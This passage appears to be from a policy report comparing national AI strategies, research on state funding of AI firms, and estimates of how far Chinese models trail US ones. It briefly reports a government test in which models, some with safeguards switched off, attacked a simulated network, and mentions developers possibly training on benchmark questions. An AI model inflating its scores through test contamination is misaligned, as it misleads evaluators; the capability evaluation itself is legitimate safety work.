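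Concentrating chips in one lab instead of spreading them across five helps only if officials can choose well. Their record so far is poor, at least by the index. If the government had concentrated its chips on one of its original five teams in 2025, it would have excluded Motif. If it had waited for the first round and backed the winner, it would have chosen LG, whose next model scored lowest of the four. The ministry did add Motif within a few months, but only because it had eliminated an extra team and needed a replacement.

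A pooled project could avoid some of this by hiring from every team instead of choosing one. The plan allows that. Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, reports that the new competition is open to companies outside the contest, and Ryu promised startups a fair chance. However, requiring entrants to find matching investment will favour conglomerates unless a startup can join a group led by one.

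The target may also move again. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the government's explanation that the AI landscape had changed, pointing out that American and Chinese models were already advancing when it designed the contest. They are still advancing as it plans the frontier project. The ministry plans to choose the contest's finalists in February 2027 and start the new project in March, so a model trained on the project's chips will have to compete with Chinese models that do not exist yet.

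### France: adopting a startup

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and the French government gradually adopted it without holding a contest. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) write that Mistral positions itself as a publicly funded European alternative, but most of its money has been private. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, was a small shareholder from the first round. Mistral's four main rounds up to September 2025 raised about €2.8 billion, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

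Political support for Mistral grew as the company did. In late 2023 France opposed binding European rules on foundation models, which would have added to Mistral's costs. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron urged people to download Mistral's chatbot. In May Bpifrance joined Mistral, Nvidia and the Emirati investor MGX in planning a huge data-centre campus near Paris. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models.

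Mistral's position against its rivals has weakened. In February 2024 it presented Mistral Large as second only to GPT-4 among models that developers could rent online. By August 2026, all four Korean contestants had overtaken the main European and Canadian models on Artificial Analysis's index, with a lowest score of 31 (Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정*). Upstage claimed that Solar Open 2 beat Mistral Medium 3.5 at following instructions and using tools (The Korea Times' *Upstage unveils Solar Open 2, open-weight AI model built for autonomous tasks* (2026)).

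Mistral's rivals spent far more than it did, so it would be wrong to blame state support for this decline. Anthropic raised about 25 times as much in its stock-market listing alone as Mistral did in those four rounds. France seems to care less about first place than about having a supplier under European law whose models the army and large companies can run on their own computers.

### India: lending chips to startups

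India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, with a budget of about 100 billion rupees, or $1.14 billion by Singh and Sengupta's conversion. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam, a startup founded two years earlier, as the first company to build a national language model with public compute, and it later added others. The government awarded Sarvam the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, with a subsidy of nearly 1 billion rupees ($12 million).

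Sarvam began by adapting foreign work. Its Sarvam-M model, from May 2025, was a small Mistral model that the company had trained further, which would have broken the Korean contest's rules. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. It said the larger one beat DeepSeek's R1 on most benchmarks, although R1 was then a year old.

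The main aim is to serve speakers of Indian languages. India has 22 officially recognised languages, and many people would rather speak to a computer than type. American companies have less reason to perfect a product for a language whose speakers can pay little, so a modest Indian model could be useful even if it never approaches the frontier. But Sarvam also has to compete at home with free products, since OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan in November 2025.

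### The Gulf: creating a developer

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had few AI companies to choose from, so their governments created developers. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute did well at first. Its Falcon 40B model led a widely used ranking of open models in mid-2023. That September, the institute released a version with 180 billion parameters, trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips.

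The institute then concentrated on smaller models, the largest of which had 34 billion parameters in May 2025, and Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models. In September 2025, a state-founded university and the technology group G42 released another Emirati model, K2 Think. They built it on Alibaba's Qwen, so it too would have failed the Korean test of independence.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created HUMAIN in May 2025 to build data centres and Arabic models. That November, the United States authorised HUMAIN and G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each, more than three times the number in South Korea's plan. HUMAIN invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI in early 2026. A government with that much capital can buy part of a foreign frontier lab instead of waiting for its own developer to catch up.

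These purchases suggest that the Gulf states want to become indispensable hosts and investors, as well as have models in Arabic. Singh and Sengupta report that the UAE also aims to run an "AI-native" government by 2027, with Microsoft as a partner. Hosting gives a country some bargaining power, but Washington still decides how many chips it gets.

### Russia: relying on a state-owned bank

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is the state-owned enterprise among these cases. The government holds half its shares plus one. The bank earned 1.58 trillion roubles in 2024, roughly $17 billion, so it could pay for AI research without investors or subsidies. It also has software engineers, a large volume of Russian-language data and millions of customers.

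Sberbank has had more trouble getting chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced technology to Russia since February 2022 and imposed full blocking sanctions on the bank that April. At the end of 2024 President Vladimir Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. In November 2025 Sberbank published a preview of GigaChat Ultra, an open-weight model with 702 billion parameters. It said it had trained the model from scratch, using a design close to DeepSeek-V3's.

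GigaChat shows that a state-owned enterprise under sanctions can train a very large model, but size is weak evidence of ability, as LG found. According to Segye Ilbo, by August 2026 only South Korea, the United States and China had models on Epoch AI's list of notable models for the year. GigaChat, a Russian model, was therefore not on it, but the list does not measure quality directly, so GigaChat's exact position remains unclear.

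Russia puts security first. Putin has called dependence on other countries' language models unacceptable, and Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, has compared countries that have their own models to nuclear powers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in Russia, which protects GigaChat from some of its strongest competitors, but Russian companies can still download Chinese models.

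### Compute, money, people and customers

The type of firm is only one difference between these countries. Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consulting firm Accenture, model a government that divides its budget among data, compute, models and local norms. A country's control over its models has two parts:

*M* = 1 − e^(−*ax*) + *θDC*, up to a maximum of 1

Here *x* is direct spending on models and *a* is how productively the country uses it. Because of the exponential term, each additional sum adds less than the last. *D* and *C* measure data and compute on a scale from 0 to 1, and *θ* sets how strongly they reinforce each other. The formula multiplies *D*, *C* and *θ*, so a country with plenty of data (0.8) but little compute (0.2) gains 0.16*θ*. Raising compute to 0.8 increases the gain to 0.64*θ*, four times as much, with no more direct spending on models.

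The equation is an assumption, not an estimate from data, but it describes Russia's difficulty reasonably well. It fits the Gulf less well, because money and chips are plentiful there. The Gulf seems to lack talent most, which the equation includes only as part of *a*. Mistral's founders had already built large models at Meta and DeepMind, and LG had five years of research behind K-EXAONE. A new institute has to attract people with that kind of experience from abroad.

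Comparing India and South Korea also suggests that compute was not enough. On paper, Sarvam's 4,096 H100s could perform more than twice as many calculations a second as the 768 B200s each Korean team had in early 2026. If Sarvam received all its H100s for six months, it had more public compute than Motif. Motif released its model several months after Sarvam, when better methods and open models to learn from were available, and the Korean teams may have used chips of their own. Still, the size of the grants does not easily explain the difference between the two countries.

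Market size affects how a developer fares after its grant ends. SK Telecom can put a model into services that millions of Koreans already pay for. Mistral can sell across the European Union, but it has to serve many languages and compete with American companies already established there. India has the most potential users but probably the least revenue per user. A startup in any of these countries has to fund its next model from a smaller market than its American or Chinese rivals have.

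The cost of staying close to the frontier also keeps rising. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a government that matched a leader's spending one year and kept its budget flat would cover only 29–50% of the leader's spending the next. They also estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

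### What is a model behind the frontier for?

In June 2026 the United States gave other governments a strong reason to want their own models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning.

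A domestic model limits the damage from such a decision even if it is worse than the foreign one. It may also help a government negotiate, because a foreign supplier cannot charge as much or impose such strict conditions when the customer has an alternative. For this purpose, keeping a team that can train models matters more than how well any one model scores.

A country can get part of the same protection more cheaply by running foreign open-weight models on its own computers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this alongside guaranteed access and shared regional projects. Bae has acknowledged that many Korean workplaces already use Chinese models (reported in 서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전*). A downloaded model keeps working if its developer stops releasing new ones, but it soon falls behind newer models. China's proposed export controls make future releases less certain.

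A firm can also distil a large domestic model into smaller ones, as SK Telecom plans to do for particular Korean industries. This does not require an American company's permission, and a model trained from the start on Korean text may pass on knowledge that a foreign one lacks. Distillation could be worthwhile even if the large model ranks well below the best models in English.

Bae has given cybersecurity as one reason for the frontier project, and it is harder to achieve with a second-rate model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government test in which models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack took 32 steps. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, completed it six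 or seven times. South Korea hopes to match China's best open-weight models, but a country that did so in July 2026 would still have been well behind the most capable attackers.

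## Does state money make AI firms more productive?

A handful of AI labs cannot show what state money does on average, because any one of them might have done just as well without it. Economists have studied much larger samples, including thousands of Chinese AI firms and more than a million patents. Large samples reduce the role of luck, but they do not remove the selection bias that arises because officials choose whom to fund. State money will look more effective than it is if they pick firms that were about to do well anyway, and less effective if they rescue struggling ones.

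### State venture capital and software output

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced the investments of 1,863 Chinese government venture capital funds up to 2023. Most of the money went into other funds first, so they followed it through up to four layers of shareholders to the companies that received it. They found 9,623 AI firms, which had received $184 billion in total. They compared state-backed and privately backed firms by how much AI software each had produced.

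At the time of investment, firms chosen by private funds had produced about three times as much software as firms chosen by state funds. Output at the state-backed firms then grew faster, rising by around 500% by the end of 2023, but the privately backed firms still had more software in total. Firms with either kind of investor produced more than firms with neither.

Faster growth from a low base can mislead, because the firm may still add fewer products than a slower-growing rival. Suppose a state-backed firm starts with one product and a privately backed firm with three. If the state-backed firm grows by 500%, it adds five products and reaches six. If the privately backed firm grows by 200%, it adds six and reaches nine.

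The timing of the count can also exaggerate how much state money raises output, because some firms with little software when the state invested may have been about to finish their first products anyway. In notes to a summary of the study, Beraja and colleagues explain that some of their comparisons adjust for a firm's age, earlier software and location. These adjustments help, but they cannot account for information that officials had and the researchers lacked. For example, a city might invest in a company that it already plans to hire. The company's output would then grow because it had a new customer, even if the investment did nothing for its research.

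Private money also accounts for some of the growth. Of the 9,623 firms, 4,115 had private investors as well, and in 71% of these cases the state invested first. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat the state's choice as a useful signal. They found that private money was much more likely to follow when a state fund had bought shares in a firm directly than when state money had reached it through another fund, and the difference was larger for firms with little software to show investors. This is reasonable evidence that private investors pay attention to what officials choose, but officials may choose more carefully when they invest directly, and private investors could have liked the same firms for the same reasons. The state may also have come first in many cases just because its funds invest at an earlier stage.

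The study describes patterns but does not show what the state money caused. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a research summary from Stanford University, notes that it is also unclear whether the results justified the cost.

### One grant programme, two answers

Research on Innofund, a Chinese grant programme for small technology firms, shows how much selection can matter. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) describes two groups of economists who reached opposite conclusions about the programme.

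Guo, Guo and Jiang matched firms that won grants with similar-looking firms that did not. The winners later obtained more patents, exported more and sold more new products. Wang, Li and Furman used the programme's internal records and regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above the cut-off for a grant with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical except for the money. Among these applicants, winning a grant did not improve a firm's chances of survival, its patenting or its ability to raise venture capital.

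The most likely explanation is that winners were already better in ways the matching could not detect, such as the quality of their staff. But a comparison around the cut-off only measures the effect on borderline applicants, so the strongest winners may still have benefited. The venture capital study has no such cut-off and its comparisons are closer to matching, which is a good reason to treat the 500% figure with caution.

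### Police contracts and face recognition

The best evidence that a state can help AI firms comes from government contracts. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied Chinese face-recognition companies, which often gain access to surveillance video when they work for the police. They examined whether this data also helped the companies make commercial products, such as software that tracks shoppers in a store.

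They identified 7,837 face-recognition firms and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. They looked only at firms that had won a police contract, because comparing these with other firms would have mixed up the effect of the data with the effects of money, reputation and political connections. They then compared firms whose first police contract was in a place with many high-resolution cameras per person with firms whose first was in a place with few. Both kinds of contract bring money and prestige, but a contract in a place with many cameras should bring more data.

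The researchers then compared each firm's output before and after its contract. After three years, allowing for the industry's general growth, firms with data-poor contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products, and firms with data-rich contracts about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products is the estimated effect of the extra data, and equals about 20% of the firms' output before the contract. The plausible range is wide, from roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more products for government customers, so the state's work did not crowd out commercial work.

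Selection is a smaller problem here than in the venture capital study. Output in the two groups had followed similar paths before the contracts. The result also held after excluding Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may be especially valuable, and after excluding contracts from a firm's home province. It also held for subsidiaries that had less reputation to gain from a contract because their parent company had already worked for the government.

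The researchers could not see how much data each firm received, so they counted cameras instead. Firms with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, so something else may have changed for them at the same time. The program that sorted products by customer was right only about 72% of the time. A firm can also release more products without getting better at recognising faces. Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data to selected firms could discourage new ones from entering the market, so the industry as a whole might not gain even if the contractors do.

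### Would government data help a language model?

Beraja and colleagues distinguish inputs that can serve government and commercial products at the same time, such as data and trained algorithms, from those that cannot, such as engineers' working hours. A contract helps a firm's commercial work if the inputs the firm can share are worth more than the time and equipment the contract uses.

Face recognition is an unusually favourable case because developers need video of the same faces from many angles, and the police have far more of it than any company. Language models learn mostly from text, much of which is on the open web, so extra government data should matter less. Frontier labs are also limited by compute and experienced researchers, and while a lab uses these to adapt a model for a ministry, it cannot use them to train the next one.

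Government data could still help with specialised work. The researchers suggest their argument might apply to health records and satellite data, and it could also apply to court files or power grid records. Such data would probably be most useful in post-training, where developers need small amounts of high-quality material. A company with access to hospital records might build a better medical assistant without getting closer to the frontier in general.

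SenseTime and iFlytek fit this pattern. Both had official access to valuable data by 2018, and neither has led China in language models. But the American trade blacklist also restricted their access to chips, and we cannot tell from two companies how much that held them back.

### National AI policies and riskier research

In *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues examined how national AI policies affect individual inventors. Their data cover about 1.6 million AI patent applications from 42 countries between 2006 and 2019. The policies include research grants, scholarships, public computing centres and ethical guidelines. They compared inventors in each adopting country, before and after the policy, with inventors in countries that had not yet adopted one.

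The study used software to compare the meaning of patent texts and counted a patent as novel if nobody else had filed a very similar one in the same year. After a country adopted an AI policy, the share of novel patents rose by 2.8 percentage points, or about 11% of its average level. But inventors filed about 9% fewer patents overall, and output weighted by later citations was 37.5% lower. These declines are relative to other countries, and inventors' output in the adopting countries still grew, but more slowly.

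A policy that encourages risk should have roughly this effect. Novel patents were about 30% more likely than others to receive no citations, but also about twice as likely to be among the most-cited 0.1%. Output began to recover about three years after a policy started. After eight years, inventors in adopting countries were producing more patents in the top 1% by citations, though still fewer patents overall.

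The evidence for the long-term result is thin. Since the patent data stop in 2019, only countries that started by 2011 have eight years of results, and the United States was the first major country to start. China launched its first national AI plans in 2016 and 2017, so the data cover at most three years of their effects. Some European countries also had fewer patents and fewer novel ones, which a shift towards risky research does not explain. Liu and colleagues suspect that official guidelines made developers less willing to experiment.

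The results also depended on whom a policy was meant to help. Support for public researchers led to fewer but more novel patents, as in the main result. Support for firms with fewer than ten employees led them to file more patents, but less novel ones. Money for startups therefore does not necessarily pay for bold research, because a small firm may use it to finish the product it was already building.

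American patents give more direct evidence, because inventors in the US must disclose government funding. In one sample, patents with federal funding were more likely than others to be novel. They were less likely to fail completely, but also less likely to reach the top 1%.

### From subsidies to shares

The evidence on ordinary subsidies is less encouraging. Since 2007, companies listed on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose their direct subsidies, which rose in total from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. Branstetter and colleagues used these disclosures to compare subsidies with total factor productivity, or how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Less productive firms received more, and their productivity then grew more slowly. The results were no better for subsidies meant for research and innovation.

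Subsidised firms did employ more people, so protecting jobs may have been part of the subsidies' purpose. SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?* adds that size predicted a firm's subsidies better than productivity did. Employment at these firms later fell again, possibly because they had manipulated their staff numbers to qualify for subsidies.

This study is also mainly descriptive. Officials may have subsidised firms because they were in decline, in which case slower growth would be a cause of the subsidy as well as a possible result. Nearly every listed company received a subsidy, so there was no good unsubsidised comparison group. Because the firms were large and mature, the findings are more relevant to an incumbent like China Telecom than to a young AI lab.

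China has since moved from subsidies towards buying shares in firms. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, compiled data on 415,662 venture capital investments, of which state funds made 107,109. The state's share of all deals fell until about 2014 and then rose to around 40% by the early 2020s. They attribute much of this rise to a 2014 change in the budget law, which made it harder for local governments to borrow and hand out subsidies. Local officials still needed economic growth to win promotion, so they turned to investment funds.

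The reform offers a way around selection, because Beijing imposed it on every city but it affected some more than others. Cities that had relied heavily on subsidies had to change the most. For a city whose subsidies had been 10% higher relative to its economy, the estimates imply the following changes after the reform:

- 3.7% more state venture capital deals
- 3.4% more private venture capital deals
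- 0.8% fewer new firms, though with more capital on average
- 2.3% more patents granted
- 6.3% more patents when weighted by citations

The increase in patents granted disappears if the analysis allows each province to follow its own trend, but the increase in citations remains. The rise in private deals is evidence against the idea that state funds drive out private investors.

The reason the patents improved is less clear, because the reform cut subsidies and increased state investment in the same cities at the same time. The new investments may have helped, but paying for fewer bad projects may also have helped, which is plausible given what Branstetter and colleagues found. The study also covers every industry, not just AI, and state funds made a larger share of their deals in manufacturing than private funds did.

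Cheng and colleagues found that state funds prefer older and larger firms. This is consistent with the finding that state funds choose AI firms with little software, because a ten-year-old robot manufacturer with a lot of capital, for example, may have written hardly any. If so, some of the "weak" AI firms in the state's portfolio were not weak, because counting software understated what they could do.

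### Does it matter how the state spreads its money?

Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, studied subsidies, tax holidays, loans and tariffs using data on all medium and large Chinese enterprises from 1998 to 2007. Such support raised productivity growth when it went to industries that were already competitive, and also when governments spread it across many firms in an industry or directed it to younger and more productive ones.

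This may help explain why other researchers have found that Chinese subsidies did little good, since those subsidies went mainly to large firms. It is also a reason to support several AI labs rather than a single national champion. But most industries in the sample had room for many firms of an efficient size, which may not be true of frontier AI.

The state's share of a firm's funding may matter too. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010) covers 21,852 firms in 25 countries that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. It counts a firm as successful if it listed its shares or another company bought it. Firms that got less than half of their venture capital from government-sponsored funds succeeded more often than firms with only private investors, while those that got more than half, but not all, succeeded less often. The few that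 got all of it from government-sponsored funds did about as well as firms with only private investors.

The benefit of a small state share appeared only when the government supported a privately owned fund, for example with tax credits or matching money, and not when it owned the fund. Firms with a large state share had poor results mainly in years when private money was plentiful. A firm that relies mostly on the state in such a year may be one that private investors have already rejected, so selection could partly explain the poor results.

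Brander and colleagues dealt with selection by using differences in how much government venture capital was available in each country and year. A firm that happens to seek funding when state funds have plenty of money is more likely to get some, whatever its quality. The pattern held in this test. However, governments may expand their funds when they expect business to improve, which this method cannot rule out.

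*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015), the journal version published five years later, again links mixed funding to success but attributes the link largely to the greater amount of money these firms raised. The benefit may therefore come from having more capital rather than from a moderate state share itself.

Mixed funding may also be more common where conditions are already good. Bai, Bernstein and colleagues, in *The Dance Between Government and Private Investors*, examined 755 public programmes around the world and found that governments work with private investors more when the government is effective and the local venture market is well developed. Brander and colleagues allow for lasting differences between countries, but this does not account for differences in how well programmes are run within the same country.

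State-owned investors supplied roughly a fifth of the money that DeepSeek raised in 2026, so DeepSeek would fall in the favourable range of the 2010 study. But the study counts a stock-market listing as a success, so Zhipu's would qualify however good or bad its models were. We can therefore infer little from the study about DeepSeek's next model.

### Averages and outliers

None of these studies measures how close a firm is to the frontier, and only the venture capital study by Beraja and colleagues measures what firms produced after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

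| Study | Measure of success | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues, on venture capital | AI software produced | 2000–2023 |
| Beraja and colleagues, on police contracts | Software products released | Contracts from 2013–2019 |
| Liu and colleagues | AI patents, their novelty and citations | 2006–2019 |
| Cheng and colleagues | New firms, patents and private investment | 2009–2021 |
| Brander and colleagues | Stock-market listing or sale | 2000–2009 |
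| Branstetter and colleagues | Productivity and employment | 2007–2018 |
| Aghion and colleagues | Productivity growth | 1998–2007 |

A company can do well on any of these measures without building a strong general model. Software counts have the same weakness as China's model registry, since they treat a minor retail app and a new language model as one product each. Patents miss much of the progress in language models, because labs often publish their methods or keep them secret. The category of AI firm is also very broad, and the venture capital study found 1.4 million by searching company registrations for terms such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation".

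Better measures would not be enough to show whether state money helps firms reach the frontier, because too few firms get there. Trivium China estimated that about 650 Chinese companies had built AI tools that other businesses could use. Suppose a random half of them received state money, and that it doubled their chance of reaching the frontier from 1% to 2%. We would expect about three frontier firms in the unfunded half and six or seven in the funded half. A standard statistical test would detect this difference less than one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 4,600 companies, far more than any country has. Governments also don't choose firms at random, which makes the effect even harder to measure.

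A programme can look like a failure in a study of average output even though it improves the country's best model. Suppose a programme pushes 50 labs towards riskier research, as AI policies seem to have done for inventors. The typical lab ends up with about a fifth less effective compute, but the spread of results, measured in powers of ten, grows from 0.60 to 0.70. The best of the 50 labs would then have about a third more effective compute than before.

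## How should the mix of firms affect an assessment of a country's AI capability?

Analysts were already judging China's language models before DeepSeek existed, and their conclusions depended partly on which developers they examined. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) surveyed 26 large models that Chinese organisations released between 2020 and 2022. The Beijing Academy of AI worked on nine of them, Alibaba on seven and Baidu on four. At least one of three state-sponsored labs, including the Beijing Academy, took part in 11 of the models. Startups took part in only two, both with larger partners. Zhipu worked with Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy, and Recurrent AI worked with Huawei.

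Ding and Xiao judged the best Chinese models "not far behind" the best Western ones, based on parameter counts and English-language tests, including one on which Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record. But they also noted that Huawei had stopped training its PanGu-α model early, and that Alibaba had cut a planned 120-day training run to 35 days, apparently for lack of computing power. They added that the Beijing Academy's Wu Dao 2.0, which the press had celebrated for its size, was a series of models rather than a single one.

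Two months later, the same two researchers were much more pessimistic in an essay written with a third. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) put China "years, not months" behind the United States. Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years. Their main examples were Wu Dao 2.0, PanGu-α and Baidu's Ernie chatbot, which Baidu had launched with prerecorded demonstrations. They expected dependence on American chips, censorship and strict regulation to hold Chinese developers back, and argued that fear of China should not stop the United States from regulating AI.

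### What DeepSeek changed

When the survey came out, Moonshot was a month old and High-Flyer had not yet created DeepSeek. DeepSeek released R1 nineteen months after the essay. The AI researcher Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 was 130 days behind the best publicly available models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14 months.

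The essay's estimate may still have been fair for the models it covered. A lag can mean the age of the American model that China's best model now matches, or the time China will need to match today's best American model. A Chinese lab that had just matched GPT-3 in mid-2023 was three years behind in the first sense. It could still catch up with GPT-4 in much less than three years, because it knew the goal was achievable and could learn from published research.

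Several of the essay's arguments have held up. Parameter counts are still a poor guide to quality, as LG's result in the South Korean contest shows, and chips are still a serious constraint. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared China to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. That comparison still seems apt, since Chinese labs later copied the design of Meta's Llama and reportedly distilled American models. The prediction about censorship and regulation has held up less well, because DeepSeek and Moonshot built strong models under those rules.

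The main mistake was treating the best-known developers as the whole industry. In early 2023 DeepSeek had no models to examine, but High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, already had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Apart from one model that ran on a national supercomputer, no developer in the survey reported using more than 2,128 chips. An analyst who had looked for large buyers of chips as well as published models would have been more likely to notice High-Flyer.

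### Five meanings of capability

"AI capability" can refer to at least five things, and a country can do well on one and badly on another:

- its best model, usually expressed as a lag behind the world's best
- the number of developers close to that model
- its resilience, or how good its best model would be if it lost a leading firm
- the government's ability to use the models
- the spread of AI through the economy

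The type of firm matters when forecasting a country's AI capability, because a startup may have to find new investors before it can build its next model. It should not affect how we rate the country's best model today, since a model's score is the same whoever owns the developer.

The type of firm matters more for the number of strong developers. Startups add to the number of attempts without needing a ministry's approval, and several in China have succeeded. CAISI (2025), the US government's AI testing centre, judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced it in April 2026, according to CAISI (2026). In June, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, made by Zhipu, as probably the best open-weight model in the world. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity tests. An assessment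 of China's capability based on any one of these companies would have been out of date within months.

State favour can add strong developers, as South Korea's public chips did with Motif. But giving all the chips to a single national champion can leave a country with no alternative if that firm fails.

### Losing the best laboratory

A country's best model and its resilience need separate measures. In a hypothetical case, Country A has two labs, whose models lag the world's best by 0 and 12 months, while Country B has three labs, with lags of 3, 4 and 5 months.

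| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best lab | 0 months | 3 months |
| Labs within six months of the frontier | 1 | 3 |
| Average lag | 6 months | 4 months |
| Lag after losing the best lab | 12 months | 4 months |

Country A's best model is three months ahead of Country B's, but losing its best lab would set A back a year, while the same loss would set B back only a month. Which position is better depends on how likely the loss is. If each country has a probability *p* of losing its best lab, A's expected lag is 12*p* months and B's is 3 + *p*, so A is ahead on average if *p* is below 3/11, or about 27%. A government that cannot tolerate a year's delay, for example because it relies on AI to defend its networks, might prefer B's position even when the risk is much smaller.

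A country rarely loses all of a lab's knowledge, because researchers can move to other firms. If the second-best lab recovers half the difference by hiring them, A falls to 6 months instead of 12, and the threshold rises to about 55%. Labour laws and employment contracts that let researchers move therefore make a country more resilient.

The type of firm affects how likely a country is to lose a frontier AI developer, and the likely cause. A startup may run out of money or lose a founder. An incumbent is less likely to go bankrupt, but its managers may decide that frontier research is not worth the cost. A state may rescue a favoured firm, though officials can also redirect its research or withdraw their support.

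Having several labs helps less when one event can hurt them all. Suppose all three labs in Country B rent chips abroad, and a new export rule delays each by four months. Their lags become 7, 8 and 9 months, and having a second lab does not help. Chinese developers faced something like this in November 2026, when Zhipu delayed its releases because of new American limits on renting chips abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese developers also faced stronger American defences against distillation.

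The test gives a reassuring result for China in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 then led Alibaba's best model by 1.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that an eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models corresponded to about four months. At that rate, losing Moonshot would have set China back by about three weeks, well within the margin of error. By November, Moonshot's lead over other Chinese developers was larger, so losing Moonshot would have set China back further.

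The United States briefly did surprisingly badly on the same test. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, on 23 October 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's new model at 55. The best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. Without Anthropic, which was then in its dispute with the Pentagon, the top score would have been Chinese. By late November, OpenAI, Google and Meta were all ahead of Moonshot on that index, so the United States would have kept the lead without Anthropic.

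### How far behind are China's best models?

Estimates made in 2026 range from about two to nine months. Some are for Chinese models and others are for open-weight models. The two groups overlap heavily because Chinese companies build most of the best open-weight models, but some Chinese models are not open-weight. Alibaba, for example, offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service.

Raschka measures the time from the day a proprietary model first reached a score to the day the weights of a model with the same score became public. CAISI compares models on a set of tests, some of which it keeps secret. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

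| Source and date | Model or group | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out; 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
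| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's estimate, September 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from measuring the lag on different days. The lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model, which is why Raschka gives two figures for the same model. If Moonshot took 100 days to release a better model, the lag would grow from 64 days to 164 and average 114. An estimate made on release day therefore makes the follower look closer than it usually is. Kimi K3 also looked best when it was new. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September.

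The choice of tests affects the estimated lag even more. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI included tests that no developer could have prepared for and estimated a lag of eight months. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a mathematics competition, but on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, similarly found that open models were 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones.

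Developers may have trained their models on questions from public tests, by accident or on purpose. They may also concentrate on the skills that well-known tests measure. Either would make a model look better on public tests than on private ones, and American developers have the same temptation. But outsiders cannot check a private test, and according to The Decoder, CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI did choose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

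CAISI combines its tests with a method that psychologists use to compare students who have sat different exams. The probability that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability, *θ*, and the task's difficulty, *δ*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

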